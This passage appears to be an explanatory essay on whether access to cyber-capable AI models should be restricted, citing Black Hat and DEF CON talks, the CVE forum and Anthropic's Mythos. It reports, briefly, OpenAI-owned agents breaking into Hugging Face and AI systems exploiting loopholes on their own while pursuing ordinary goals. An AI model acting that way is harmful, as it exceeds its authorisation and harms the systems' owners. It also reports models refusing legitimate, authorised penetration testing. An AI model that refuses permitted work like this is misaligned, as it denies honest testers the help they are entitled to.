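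CyberWire's *Frontier models and the future of cyber defense* (2026) records two speakers at Black Hat that week arguing for each approach. Clint Gibler of OpenAI defended the company's tiered system. Anyone can use its main models to find bugs or analyse logs, while only vetted people and companies get models that will do more offensive work, such as writing exploits. OpenAI aims to help defenders as much as possible and attackers as little as possible.

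Robby Winchester of SpecterOps, which tests companies' security by attacking them, argued for less restricted models. A penetration test looks the same as a criminal attack, and only the client's permission makes it legal. A model that refuses to attack anything therefore also refuses to help honest testers, including those who test AI agents for prompt injection. Winchester also noted that openly available models may have no such limits. The two speakers disagree less than they appear to, since OpenAI's programme is for people like Winchester's staff. Both companies would also gain from the programme, OpenAI by selling access and SpecterOps by receiving it.

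Ken Williams of Broadcom told the CVE Program's forum that the best cybersecurity models require money and infrastructure that many organisations and researchers don't have. In June 2026 Anthropic gave 150 more organisations access to its Mythos model, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But a volunteer who maintains widely used software may still lack access while receiving large numbers of AI-written bug reports from people who have it.

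Adkins and Jeff Moss, the founder of Black Hat, agreed at the 2025 conference that AI would help defenders, according to IT Brew's *At Black Hat, security pros say defenders have AI edge against adversaries* (2025). One argument for this is that software has a finite number of bugs, so defenders with good models could eventually find them all. *The dual-use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces this argument to Mozilla's account of the bugs Mythos found, but warns against treating security as a contest between a good model and a bad one.

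Finding a bug also protects nobody until someone fixes it. Participants in the CVE forum described maintainers struggling with duplicate and false reports. However, Chris Nims of Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes under discussion needed no human changes. If that holds elsewhere, wider access could help defenders a great deal, but many software projects lack the engineers that a large bank has to review the fixes.

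In a separate DEF CON speech, published as *AI doesn’t have to go rogue to break the world* (Schneier, 2026), Schneier argues that the usual debate leaves out the most important danger. He thinks people hacking AI systems matters less than people using AI to hack, or AI systems exploiting loopholes on their own while pursuing an ordinary goal. Vetting users does little to prevent the last of these, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which would have passed its own vetting.

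To judge limits on access to a capable model, researchers would need to compare how quickly defenders fix flaws with how quickly attackers exploit them, before and after the model becomes widely available. They would also need to know how soon open models can do the same work. Limits could give defenders time for major repairs if that takes years, but if it takes a few months, they will help only those who have access and enough staff to fix the flaws they find before everyone else can find them.
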